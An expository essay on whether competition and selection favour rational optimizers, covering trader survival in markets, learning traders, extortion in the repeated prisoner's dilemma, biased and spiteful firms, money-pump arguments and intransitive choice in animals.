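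Suppose the economy grows by 2% per period and two traders have the same discount factor. One mistakenly believes the probability of rain is 0.55 and has a risk aversion of 2. The other has accurate beliefs but a risk aversion of 2.3. The accurate trader's higher risk aversion puts it at a disadvantage of 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.006 per period. The mistaken trader wins because the disadvantage from its belief is smaller, at 0.0051 per period.

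*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) studies two traders who have the same discount factor and utility function but different beliefs. The less accurate trader vanishes if either the total supply of goods or relative risk aversion is bounded. If neither is bounded, that trader may survive, because as both traders grow richer and more averse to risk, a huge difference in marginal utility may correspond to only a small difference in consumption. In one example, the two traders eventually consume equal shares even though they disagree more and more.

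A trader can also influence prices without surviving. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) models traders who consume only at a distant final date. One trader believes that dividends will shrink by about 1% per period, when they actually grow by 12%. With logarithmic utility, he never survives. Yet a quarter of the way to the final date, when the rational trader almost certainly owns nearly everything, the share price can be about five times as volatile as if everyone were rational. This is because the pessimist has bet on extremely bad outcomes, which are very unlikely but have a large effect on the current price because money would be so valuable if they happened.

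This effect may be less general than it looks. In a 2009 model where traders consume throughout, Kogan and colleagues found that the less accurate trader has no lasting effect on the prices of Arrow securities if relative risk aversion is bounded.

The standard models also use one number for two traits, dislike of risk and reluctance to shift consumption over time. The economist Jaroslav Borovička separated them in a 2020 paper, which QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains. An optimist in his model holds more of the risky asset and so earns more for bearing risk, but larger swings in her wealth slow its long-run growth. Her optimism also changes how much she saves. In the standard model, these effects combine so that only accuracy matters. When the two traits are separate, a mistaken trader can survive or even come to hold nearly all the wealth,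 although markets are complete and both traders have the same preferences.

### When traders cannot bet against a mistake

Real markets do not offer a security for every event. Blume and Easley construct an example with only one asset, which two equally patient traders buy from a third. The first buyer knows that the asset doubles her money each period, while the second wrongly believes that it triples his. Both prefer to save more when they expect a higher return, so the first saves a quarter of her wealth and the second saves three-eighths of his.

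Both earn the same actual return, but the optimist keeps reinvesting more. The accurate buyer starts with half of their combined wealth, and her share falls to 40% in the second period and about 2.5% by the tenth. She knows he is wrong but has no way to bet on it. In a similar example with an extra security for such bets, the optimist's share would shrink toward zero instead.

Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and optimism would not help someone who saves less when they expect a higher return. But other work suggests that the problem is more general. Blume and Easley describe a model by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, with only money and one risky asset, in which the market can drive out a patient trader with correct beliefs. Selection still eliminates someone in that model, but beliefs don't determine who.

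### Traders who learn

The mistaken traders discussed so far never change their beliefs. A *Bayesian* trader starts with a weighted list of possible probabilities and shifts weight towards those that best predicted what happened. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares such traders with *no-regret learners*, a type of algorithm common in computer science. Regret here is the extra logarithmic growth in wealth that a trader would have gained from the best fixed portfolio, chosen with hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per period falls towards zero, and the learner doesn't need a list of possibilities that includes the truth.

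In the complete-market model, the change in the log of two traders' wealth ratio equals the difference in their regret. A trader therefore survives only if its total regret stays within a fixed distance of every rival's, so low average regret is not enough for survival.

A Bayesian whose finite list of candidate probabilities includes the true one meets this standard. Her wealth is a weighted average of what she would have had by betting according to each one from the start. If she starts with equal weight on ten candidates, she always has at least a tenth of the wealth she would have had by knowing the true probability.

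Learners who start with fewer assumptions do worse. If a Bayesian gives some weight to every probability in a continuous range, her regret grows roughly as half the logarithm of time. Her wealth relative to an informed rival's therefore falls to about a tenth of its previous level each time the number of periods rises a hundredfold. She learns the true probability, but her share of wealth still shrinks towards zero because she lost too much while learning. The same happens to no-regret learners whose regret keeps growing.

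The ranking reverses if the Bayesian's list leaves out the true probability, even if the closest value on it is only slightly off. She settles on that value and loses at a steady rate, so any no-regret learner eventually drives her out, though this may take a long time. Easley and colleagues simulated a market where the true probability was 0.7 and the closest value on her list was 0.8. During the first 10,000 periods, she still held at least half of the wealth about half the time. By the second half of a million-period run, her rival held almost all of the wealth almost all the time.

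Small errors in updating also prevent a Bayesian from settling on the truth. Suppose she randomly gives her earlier beliefs 1% too much or 1% too little weight at each step. The errors average zero, but one error in each direction multiplies the influence of old evidence by 1.01 × 0.99, or 0.9999, so that influence gradually fades. Easley and colleagues proved that her beliefs never converge and that her regret grows in proportion to time. Errors this small may do little practical damage, since old evidence would typically take about 14,000 periods to lose half its influence.

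A changing world is probably a more serious problem. Suppose a Bayesian believes the probability of an event is either 0.7 or 0.3, and it has been 0.7 for 1,000 periods. If it then switches to 0.3, she will need about 1,000 more periods to consider the two values equally likely.

Easley and colleagues propose two remedies. One adds a little weight to every possibility after each update, so that none becomes too unlikely to recover. The other starts as a Bayesian and switches permanently to a no-regret method if it falls too far behind. Both keep regret bounded, at least on average or with high probability, when the Bayesian's original assumptions are right and the world does not change. Otherwise regret can keep growing, and a trader using either method could still vanish when competing with a rival who knew the truth throughout.

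### New traders who copy old ones

These results describe how wealth shifts within a fixed group of traders, but new traders keep entering real markets and copying strategies that seem to work. De Long and colleagues found that if a few newcomers in each generation switch to whichever strategy recently earned more, and dividends are risky, optimistic noise traders can remain a substantial part of the market indefinitely. If newcomers instead compare the utility that earlier traders obtained, which takes risk into account, noise traders almost disappear.

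Zhang's *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models selection among strategies more abstractly. Disciplined traders profit from the mispricing that impulsive traders cause. Impulsive traders benefit because disciplined ones make it easier to trade and keep prices closer to their proper level. Each type therefore does better when it is rare, and if their costs are not too different, the market settles at a stable mixture of the two. In Zhang's numerical example, 37.5% of traders are disciplined in the long run.

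Cheaper algorithmic and AI trading would lower disciplined traders' costs. If their extra costs in the example fell to zero, their share would rise to 62.5%. They would take over completely only if trading became cheaper for them than for impulsive traders by a large enough margin. But if many disciplined traders used similar data and models, Zhang suggests, the two types might start to harm each other instead. The market would then move towards whichever type was already common enough.

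The model shows that impulsive traders can persist if they benefit enough from disciplined ones, but it assumes that benefit instead of deriving it from prices. Zhang has not yet tested the model against data on who trades in real markets.

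## Extortion and cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A single trader in a large market barely moves prices, so her rivals have no reason to react to her in particular. But when only two players meet, each one's result depends heavily on how the other reacts. The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0.

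In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, so two players who maximize their own scores both defect and get 1 point each. If they play many rounds, they can base their choices on earlier rounds. A player using *tit for tat*, for example, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

### A strategy that never loses a match

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two players' scores, no matter how the other plays. The best known are *extortion strategies*, which keep a player's average surplus at a fixed multiple of her opponent's. A player's surplus is the amount by which her score exceeds 1, the score for mutual defection.

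She needs to remember only the last round. With a multiple of three, she could play as follows:

| Last round | Her surplus | His surplus | Hers minus three times his | Probability that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is 1 if she has just cooperated or 0 if she has just defected, plus 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13. The fourth column therefore determines how much her probability of cooperating rises or falls after each round. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling forever. The fourth column must then also average zero, which means that her average surplus is three times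 his. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a general proof along these lines.

If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so she averages 3.73 and he averages 1.91. If he always defects, both average 1. He gets his highest score by cooperating in every round, even though most of the gain goes to her.

Here the extorter follows a fixed rule and exploits the optimizer. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who kept making small changes that raised his own score against an extorter with a multiple of five. In every run he ended up cooperating fully, which gave him 1.59 and her 3.94. His only alternative was to refuse to cooperate in the hope that she would demand less, which can work only if she can change her strategy.

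### Why extorters do badly in a population

In a population, extorters also meet each other. Eventually both defect in the same round and neither cooperates again, so each scores 1 per round for the rest of the game, compared with 3 per round for each of two unconditional cooperators.

The next table gives long-run average scores against the extorter with a multiple of three. A player using *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats her last move if it earned 3 or 5 and otherwise changes it. A generous player always cooperates after mutual cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection.

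| Strategy | Its score against an extorter | The extorter's score against it | Its score against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 | 3 |
| Mildly generous | 1.29 | 1.86 | 3 |

The extorter never scores less than her opponent. But in a large population, a rare extorter can spread only if she scores more against the majority than its members score against each other. Of the three cooperative strategies, she can do this only against unconditional cooperation. Even against unconditional cooperators, extorters stop spreading at four-ninths of the population, because by then too many of their opponents are other extorters. Everyone in that mixture averages about 2.52, but a newcomer who always defected would average 3.22, so the mixture is unlikely to last.

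Win-stay, lose-shift players and generous players lose every match against an extorter, but in a large population they earn a higher average payoff than the extorters, whatever the mix of strategies.

Adami and Hintze (2012, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*) found the same pattern with another of Press and Dyson's strategies, which holds every opponent to an average score of 2. A player using it beats a win-stay, lose-shift player by about 2.45 to 2. But two players using it score only 2 each, while two win-stay, lose-shift players score 3 each. In simulations with 1,024 players, win-stay, lose-shift took over even when it started with 40% of the population. When Adami and Hintze started a population with only the score-fixing strategy and allowed mutations, the strategy evolved into a more cooperative one.

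Adami and Hintze also considered coercive players who can recognize each other. If such players cooperate among themselves and coerce everyone else, they can drive out unconditional defectors once they make up more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because rivals would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

### Generous strategies

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which strategies do well instead. When cooperation breaks down, a generous player's score falls further below the score for mutual cooperation than her opponent's does, so she can tie with him but never outscore him. With the strategy in the table, her opponent's score falls two-thirds as far as hers. She scores 0.86 against an unconditional defector, who scores 1.57. Yet in a large population of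 these two types, generous players average more than defectors once they make up more than an eleventh of it, because they score 3 with each other.

Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no newcomer with a different strategy has a better than random chance of taking over the population. In a simplified version of the game, with weak selection and N players, they proved that a generous strategy of this type is robust if the opponent's loss is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of the generous player's. This fraction is 58% in a population of 10 and just over half in a population of 1,000. A player who shields defectors from much more of the loss is too generous to be robust.

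They then simulated populations that could try any strategy based on the last round. All but the very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. This doesn't mean generosity is best against every set of rivals. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all settings.

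### People against extorters

People do not always give in to extortion, even when giving in would earn them more money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds each at ten cents a point. Each student faced one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous, without knowing whether the opponent was a person or a machine. A student would have earned the most against any of the programs by always cooperating.

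The extortionate programs earned more than the students who played them, but less than the generous programs. They averaged 19.2 and 20.8 cents per round, compared with 23.5 and 23.7 cents for the generous ones. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated. Refusing to cooperate cost both sides money. Against the harsher extorter, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned 2.9 cents less.

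The students might have been punishing unfairness, or they might not have had time to work out the best reply. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested both explanations with 256 students in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016). They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students knew they were playing a computer. Extortion did better than generosity only in the 500-round game in which students knew this. In that game, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

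Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Students needed time to learn, and they accepted an unequal split more readily from a machine. Press and Dyson's prediction holds for people who care only about their own score, but many people apparently also care about how the other player treats them.

### When extortion persists

In very small populations, an extorter's effect on her rivals' scores can outweigh her own low score. Suppose she plays against two people who use win-stay, lose-shift, and they also play each other. She averages 2.36, while each of them averages only 2.23, scoring 1.45 against her and 3 against the other. With nine such rivals, she still averages 2.36, but they average 2.83 because they mostly play each other. In the 2012 simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten.

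Extorters can also do well in a large population if they play only against members of another population, because they then never meet other extorters. Hilbe and colleagues modelled animals and the microbes living inside them. When the microbes evolved faster than their hosts, the hosts evolved to extort them and, in one simulation, took more than 90% of the surplus. The slower side wins because it keeps its strategy long enough to make cooperation the other side's best reply. A faster-evolving extorter would soon start defecting against the cooperators, who would then stop cooperating.

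Unequal power can have a similar effect among people. In Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group played separate games with two partners. In some groups, this player could replace one partner every ten rounds with a waiting player who was earning nothing. With that power, 13 of 29 players became extorters, compared with 1 of 17 without it. The 13 extorters averaged 27.1 cents per interaction, while the 16 others with the same power averaged 22.1. Since players chose whether to extort, some of this gap may reflect differences between their partners.

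A prize for beating the other player can also lead people to extort. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had students play each other for 49 rounds. In some pairs, a player could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead of the partner. Cooperation fell from 55% without a bonus to 35% with one, and some players began to extort. These extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in pairs without a bonus, and came out ahead only after collecting the bonus.

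Extortion may also require partners to see more than the last move. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a related game in which only one of the two players could gain from extortion. When partners could see how often this player had cooperated, 10 of 29 players earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid. When partners saw only the player's last move, none of 27 did. Partners who can see the record can tolerate occasional defections and still punish a player who defects too often.

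### Optimizers who fail to displace a bad strategy

An extorter's success depends on which opponents she meets and how they respond, and the same is true of optimizers in general. Whether an agent survives selection depends on how well it does relative to its rivals, and their behaviour depends partly on what kind of agent it is.

Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, showed that optimizers can fail to drive out players who use a *dominated* strategy, one that does worse than some alternative whatever everyone else does. Their example adds a fourth option, D, to a version of rock-paper-scissors. Players who match on A, B or C get 1 each. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C; the winner gets 2.35 and the loser gets nothing. D earns 1.1 against A, B or C and nothing against D, while A, B and C each earn 0.1 against D.

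D is always a mistake, because a player who picked A, B or C at random would do better, averaging about 1.12 against any of those three and 0.1 against D. Suppose half the population always plays D, and the other half are optimizers who choose the best reply to what everyone did in the last period. If the optimizers all played A last time, each switches to B, expecting to earn about 1.23. But because they all switch, they earn 1 against each other and 0.1 against the D players, an average of 0.55. The D players also average 0.55, earning 1.1 in half their games and nothing in the rest.

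The optimizers then move to C and back to A, always one step behind. If optimizers make up more than half the population, D players earn more and spread. If optimizers make up less than half, they spread instead, so the population returns to equal numbers of optimizers and D players.

These optimizers fail because they don't account for others reasoning as they do. One who foresaw the switch to B would play C and earn about 1.23, although that advantage would disappear if everyone else learned to do the same. But Dekel and Scotchmer also proved that dominated strategies die out if players can inherit every possible random mixture of options and all of these mixtures are present at the start. In this game, a lineage that picked A, B and C at random would outgrow the D players without any optimizing.

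### A mistaken goal that others react to

A bias affects an agent's payoff directly, by changing what the agent does, and indirectly, by changing what others do. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2005), in *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences*, point out that a small bias has almost no direct effect, because it moves the agent only slightly away from the best choice. The indirect effect can be much larger.

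*The Evolution of Biased Perceptions* (Heifetz and Spiegel, 2001) gives an example that fits two firms selling the same product. Suppose that production costs nothing and that the price is 30 minus the firms' total output. A realist knows this. An optimist overestimates demand by 20% and believes that the price is 36 minus total output. Each firm knows what the other believes and maximizes the profit it expects to make.

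| Firms | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two realists | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 and 100 |
| Optimist and realist | 14 and 8 | 8 | 112 and 64 |
| Two optimists | 12 and 12 | 6 | 72 and 72 |

The optimist produces too much, and the realist cuts back because producing more would lower its own profit. The optimist therefore earns more than it would as a realist. Once optimists are common, a realist who meets one earns only 64, while an optimist who meets another earns 72. Heifetz and Spiegel show that in this case selection leads the whole population to an optimism of exactly 20% from almost any starting mixture. Everyone then earns less than if all had remained realists.

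The advantage depends on rivals noticing the bias. If the realist mistook the optimist for another realist, it would produce 10. The optimist would then produce 13 and earn 91, less than the 100 it would have earned with accurate beliefs. Heifetz and Spiegel found that biased types can take over even if rivals recognize them only some of the time. In other kinds of interaction, moderate pessimism is an advantage for the same reason.

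The result is fairly general. According to *What to maximize if you must* (2007), in almost every game a player benefits from some degree of almost any distortion of her goals, so selection will not lead the population to maximize its true payoffs. Heifetz and colleagues present this line of work as a challenge to Alchian's and Friedman's arguments. The result doesn't contradict Sandroni's finding that accurate traders survive, because a trader too small to affect prices gains nothing from others knowing that she is biased.

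### The spiteful firm

*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer 1989) showed that a firm can outlast its rivals by deliberately giving up profit when firms have market power, meaning that their output affects the price. A spiteful firm lowers its competitors' chances of survival more than its own.

In the market above, suppose that one of two realists raises its output from 10 to 15 while the other stays at 10. The price falls to 5, so the spiteful firm earns 75 and its rival earns 50. The spiteful firm has given up 25 to cost its rival 50. If the rival then maximizes its own profit, it cuts its output to 7.5 and earns about 56, but the spiteful firm's profit rises to 112.5, so the rival falls further behind.

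No output can beat 15 in this market. If the rival produces x, a spiteful firm that produces 15 earns (15 − x)² more than its rival, which is never negative. But if both firms produce 15, the price falls to zero and neither makes a profit. *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot* (2025) shows that this happens generally when two firms each try to earn more than the other. The only unbeatable output is half the total output at which the price just covers the cost of production, so neither firm profits if both choose it.

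Spite matters most when there are few competitors. With 100 firms, ordinary profit maximizers would already push the price down to about 0.30, leaving little profit to destroy. Selection also favours spite only if survival depends on doing better than rivals, for instance because there is room for only one firm or because newcomers copy whichever firm earned the most. If a firm survives as long as it can pay its bills, giving up profit only endangers it. (Profit maximizers can still go bankrupt by paying out too much of their cash.) Investors who can choose between industries also weaken selection for spite, since two firms that have destroyed each other's profits are a poor investment whichever is ahead.

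## Cyclic preferences and the money pump

Dekel and Scotchmer's optimizers did badly because of how others behaved. According to a well-known argument, by contrast, other agents will exploit anyone who fails to optimize. If a person's preferences are inconsistent, someone can take her money through trade and give her nothing in return. On this argument, only agents that act like expected-utility maximizers will keep their wealth in the long run.

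Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function fits these *cyclic* preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. The agent owns A and will pay a dollar to swap any item for one it prefers. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, but three dollars poorer. If it starts with $300, it will be broke after 100 rounds.

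Philosophers call this a *money pump*. It is closely related to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets or trades that guarantees a loss. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a version in which only the last of the three swaps costs anything, so even a tiny fee leaves the agent worse off.

### From a pump to selection

*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes two conclusions that economists draw from such examples. One is that the trades will bankrupt inconsistent consumers, who will then play no important role in the economy. The other is that such trades are rare, so the preferences that lead to them must be rare too. The second conclusion is doubtful, since the trades may be rare only because nobody offers them.

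Selection against cyclic preferences requires someone who knows about the cycle, has the right items to sell and keeps coming back to trade. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) argues that deliberate money pumping is uncommon because most people we deal with are neutral or cooperative. It makes an exception for investment markets, where it recommends removing cyclic preferences when we notice them.

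The losses must also exceed the cost of being consistent. Suppose an agent meets such a trader once a year and catches on after ten rounds, losing $30. If keeping all its preferences consistent would take $50 worth of effort a year, a consistent rival would end up poorer.

Finally, the agent must neither foresee the trader's plan nor learn from its losses. Foresight can stop the simple pump if the agent reasons backwards from the last offer. It knows that if it holds B at that point, it will pay for A. Taking B at the second stage therefore means ending up with A, and the agent would rather keep C, so it refuses the second swap. It pays one dollar for C, which it wanted, and makes no further trades.

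The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz shows in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a persistent trader can defeat this reasoning. Suppose the trader will visit three times, each time offering whatever the agent prefers to the item it holds.

- **Last visit.** The agent will accept the offer, because nothing comes after it.
- **Second visit.** If the agent holds C, it can take B now and A on the last visit, or keep C now and take B on the last visit. It prefers to end with A, so it accepts.
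- **First visit.** The agent holds A. If it accepts the offer, it will go through C and B and back to A. If it refuses, it will get C on the second visit and B on the last. It prefers A to B, so it accepts.

The agent ends up with A and three dollars less, even though it foresaw every step. It could have kept its money by refusing all three offers, but it expects to accept one later. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that Gustafsson's pumps against agents with foresight also assume that only what can still happen matters to a choice. An agent that remembers where it started and sticks to a plan can avoid the pump.

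### Competition among traders

Even an agent that does not learn may be safe if several traders compete for its business. Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved this in *Safety in Markets* for people whose preferences change over time. Laibson gives the example of a consumer called Naif, who has 3 units of consumption for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. Each day, he gives every later day half the weight of the present one. On the first day he therefore wants equal amounts for the second and third days, and he does not foresee that on the second day he will want twice as much for that day as for the third.

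| Naif's consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader can make offers that Naif only just accepts, and keep the difference. Naif ends up with less on every day and about 6% less in total. Competing traders must offer better prices, and in this example they trade a unit of consumption on one day for a unit on another. Naif moves half a unit to the third day and later moves it back, losing nothing. He would also be safe from the single trader if he could predict his own change of mind.

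The theorem assumes that how much a person values consumption on one day does not depend on consumption on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives an alternative condition that also prevents people from trading themselves into poverty. Neither result is about cycles among A, B and C, but competition should reduce the agent's losses there too. If a swap costs a trader one cent, rivals will undercut the one-dollar fee until it is close to a cent, and a round will cost the agent about three cents. Enough rounds could still ruin the agent. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading has costs, Dutch books are plausible only if people wrongly predict their own behaviour.

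Competition does not protect people from every bad outcome. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days trades her way to 3, 2 and 1, which she likes less on each day than what she started with. Her total is still 6, so this is not a Dutch book, but she has saved less. In Blume and Easley's markets, people who save less lose their share of wealth.

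Hidden fees can also survive competition. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, half of customers overlook $60 of fees, and the rest avoid them with $10 worth of effort. In Laibson's model, competition lowers the advertised price to $70, so careless customers pay $130 while careful ones bear a cost of $80, including their effort. An honest bank would have to charge everyone $100. It could warn careless customers about its rival's fees, but once warned, they would do better to stay with the rival and avoid the fees. Careless customers therefore pay $30 a year more than they would at the honest bank. This can go on for decades without ruining anyone, and a bank that profits from careless customers has good reason to keep them solvent.

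### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Expected-utility theory requires more than an absence of cycles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
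- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents who violate these conditions must choose dominated options, meaning that they end up with something they consider worse than what they could have had. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern exploitation. The Dutch book theorems restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, assumes completeness and transitivity.

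Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose a woman cannot decide between a job as a nurse and a job as a carpenter. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for nursing would settle the matter. If it doesn't, she has a gap in her preferences. She might then swap the higher-paid nursing job for the carpentry job, and later swap that for the nursing job at its original pay. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her $100 a year.

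She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the better-paid nursing job, she refuses the worse-paid one and stays a carpenter. Thornley shows that agents can always follow this rule without acting against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they can reason backwards. The rule protects them from every pump aimed at incomplete preferences, so selection would not remove them for being exploitable.

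Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness and the other three conditions, but his pumps for those three assume completeness. If Thornley is right, those arguments do not apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences. The writer John Wentworth replied that such agents will tend to make commitments that fill the gaps. Thornley answers that Wentworth considered only agents that follow one short-sighted rule for accepting trades. Thornley's answer seems right for agents with good memories, though an agent that forgot what it had turned down could still end up worse off.

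### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes a different objection, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Give a utility of one to the exact sequence of actions that the agent takes and zero to every other sequence, and the agent is a perfect maximizer. Even the agent that pays three dollars to get A back might simply enjoy swapping. So consistency does not imply goal-directedness. The mouse that moves at random also fits some utility function, but no goal helps an observer predict where it will go next. (Shah thinks AI systems may still become goal-directed for other reasons, such as people wanting them to achieve goals.)

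Selection avoids part of this problem because it depends on money or offspring, regardless of what the agent enjoys. But then consistency offers little protection. Someone who values each swap at two dollars for its own sake has consistent preferences and will pay the trader every time. The coin player who stakes everything on each favourable toss satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions but still goes broke, without anyone exploiting her.

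### Waste without a swindler

The argument is more convincing when it does not depend on a swindler. Suppose a delivery company pays $40 to save an hour of driving in the north but refuses to pay $10 to save an hour in the south. It could spend the same $40 in the south and save four hours instead of one. A rival that did so would have lower costs, even if nobody exploited the first company. To avoid this kind of waste, a company must value an hour at the same rate everywhere, as it would if it were maximizing a utility function.

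This version requires a measurable resource and a goal that selection rewards, but firms and foraging animals often have both. It supports only as-if maximization, since a company could come to spend consistently by copying a successful rival. It does not show that agents need complete preferences about everything.

Financial markets also have traders who exploit inconsistent prices. Suppose a currency dealer sells pounds for $1.30 and euros for £0.90, and buys euros for $1.20. Anyone can turn $1.17 into £0.90, then into one euro, then into $1.20, and repeat the trades for a profit of $0.03 each time. Economists call such riskless profits *arbitrage*. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, argue that where people can measure and exchange things in money, the absence of arbitrage amounts to expected-utility maximization. On their view, individuals appear to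 optimize deliberately because they have adapted to the market. The original argument is probably strongest in financial markets, but few agents outside finance face traders who search their prices for mistakes.

### Cyclic choices in animals

If inconsistency were very harmful in nature, animals should choose consistently, and many do. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists studies that found transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies and even slime moulds. Male fruit flies ranked females from ten inbred strains in one consistent order. In the paper's own experiments, worms chose between foods as if maximizing utility.

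Other animals are less consistent. The biologist Thomas Waite let 12 wild gray jays in Ontario collect raisins from wire-mesh tubes. The larger rewards were deeper inside, where a bird presumably felt less safe. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options.

| Options | Average share of choices for the smaller reward |
|---|---|
| One raisin at 28 cm or two at 42 cm | 71% |
| Two raisins at 42 cm or three at 56 cm | 82% |
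| One raisin at 28 cm or three at 56 cm | 48% |

All 12 jays chose one raisin over two, and two over three, more than half the time. None significantly preferred one raisin to three. This violates transitivity, but it isn't a clear cycle. Three jays seemed to prefer three raisins to one, but this was no longer significant after Waite corrected for the number of tests. The jays may have followed a simple rule of going deeper only if the extra reward was large enough.

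*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a cycle in worms' preferences among three smells. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can have cyclic majority preferences even if each member ranks the options consistently, but the researchers ruled out this explanation. However, they had adjusted the doses to find a combination that produced a cycle, so the result is weak evidence that worms often meet such cycles in the soil.

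Some apparent inconsistency comes from differences in hunger. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, researchers produced irrational-looking choices by changing the animals' energy reserves, and these choices disappeared when reserves were kept equal. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that hunger made monkeys' choices more consistent, perhaps because mistakes matter more to a hungry animal. One monkey, Ada, made some cyclic choices between foods when she was full. In humans, the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many experiments designed to produce intransitive choices fit people whose preferences are transitive but vary from moment to moment.

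No trader was exploiting any of these animals. A jay that chooses inconsistently still flies away with raisins every time.

### When maximizing fitness produces a cycle

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that strategies that maximize fitness can produce intransitive choices. An option that an animal does not take now may still affect its decision, because that option insures the animal against bad luck later.

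Suppose a bird starves unless it finds at least two meals in two days. It can try one food each day, and the same two foods are available both days.

- Seeds provide one meal with a probability of 70%, and otherwise nothing.
- Beetles provide two meals with a probability of 20%, one with a probability of 40%, and otherwise nothing.
- Moths provide two meals with a probability of 36%, and otherwise nothing.

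The next table shows the bird's chance of survival if it makes the best choice on the second day.

| Foods available | Chance of survival by first choice | Better first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and beetles | Seeds 55.0%, beetles 56.0% | Beetles |
| Beetles and moths | Beetles 58.4%, moths 59.0% | Moths |
| Seeds and moths | Seeds 59.8%, moths 59.0% | Seeds |

The bird should choose beetles over seeds, moths over beetles, and seeds over moths. Seeds are a better start when the alternative is moths than when it is beetles, because moths are a better fallback. If the bird finds nothing on the first day, it needs two meals at once, and moths give it a 36% chance of that, compared with 20% for beetles.

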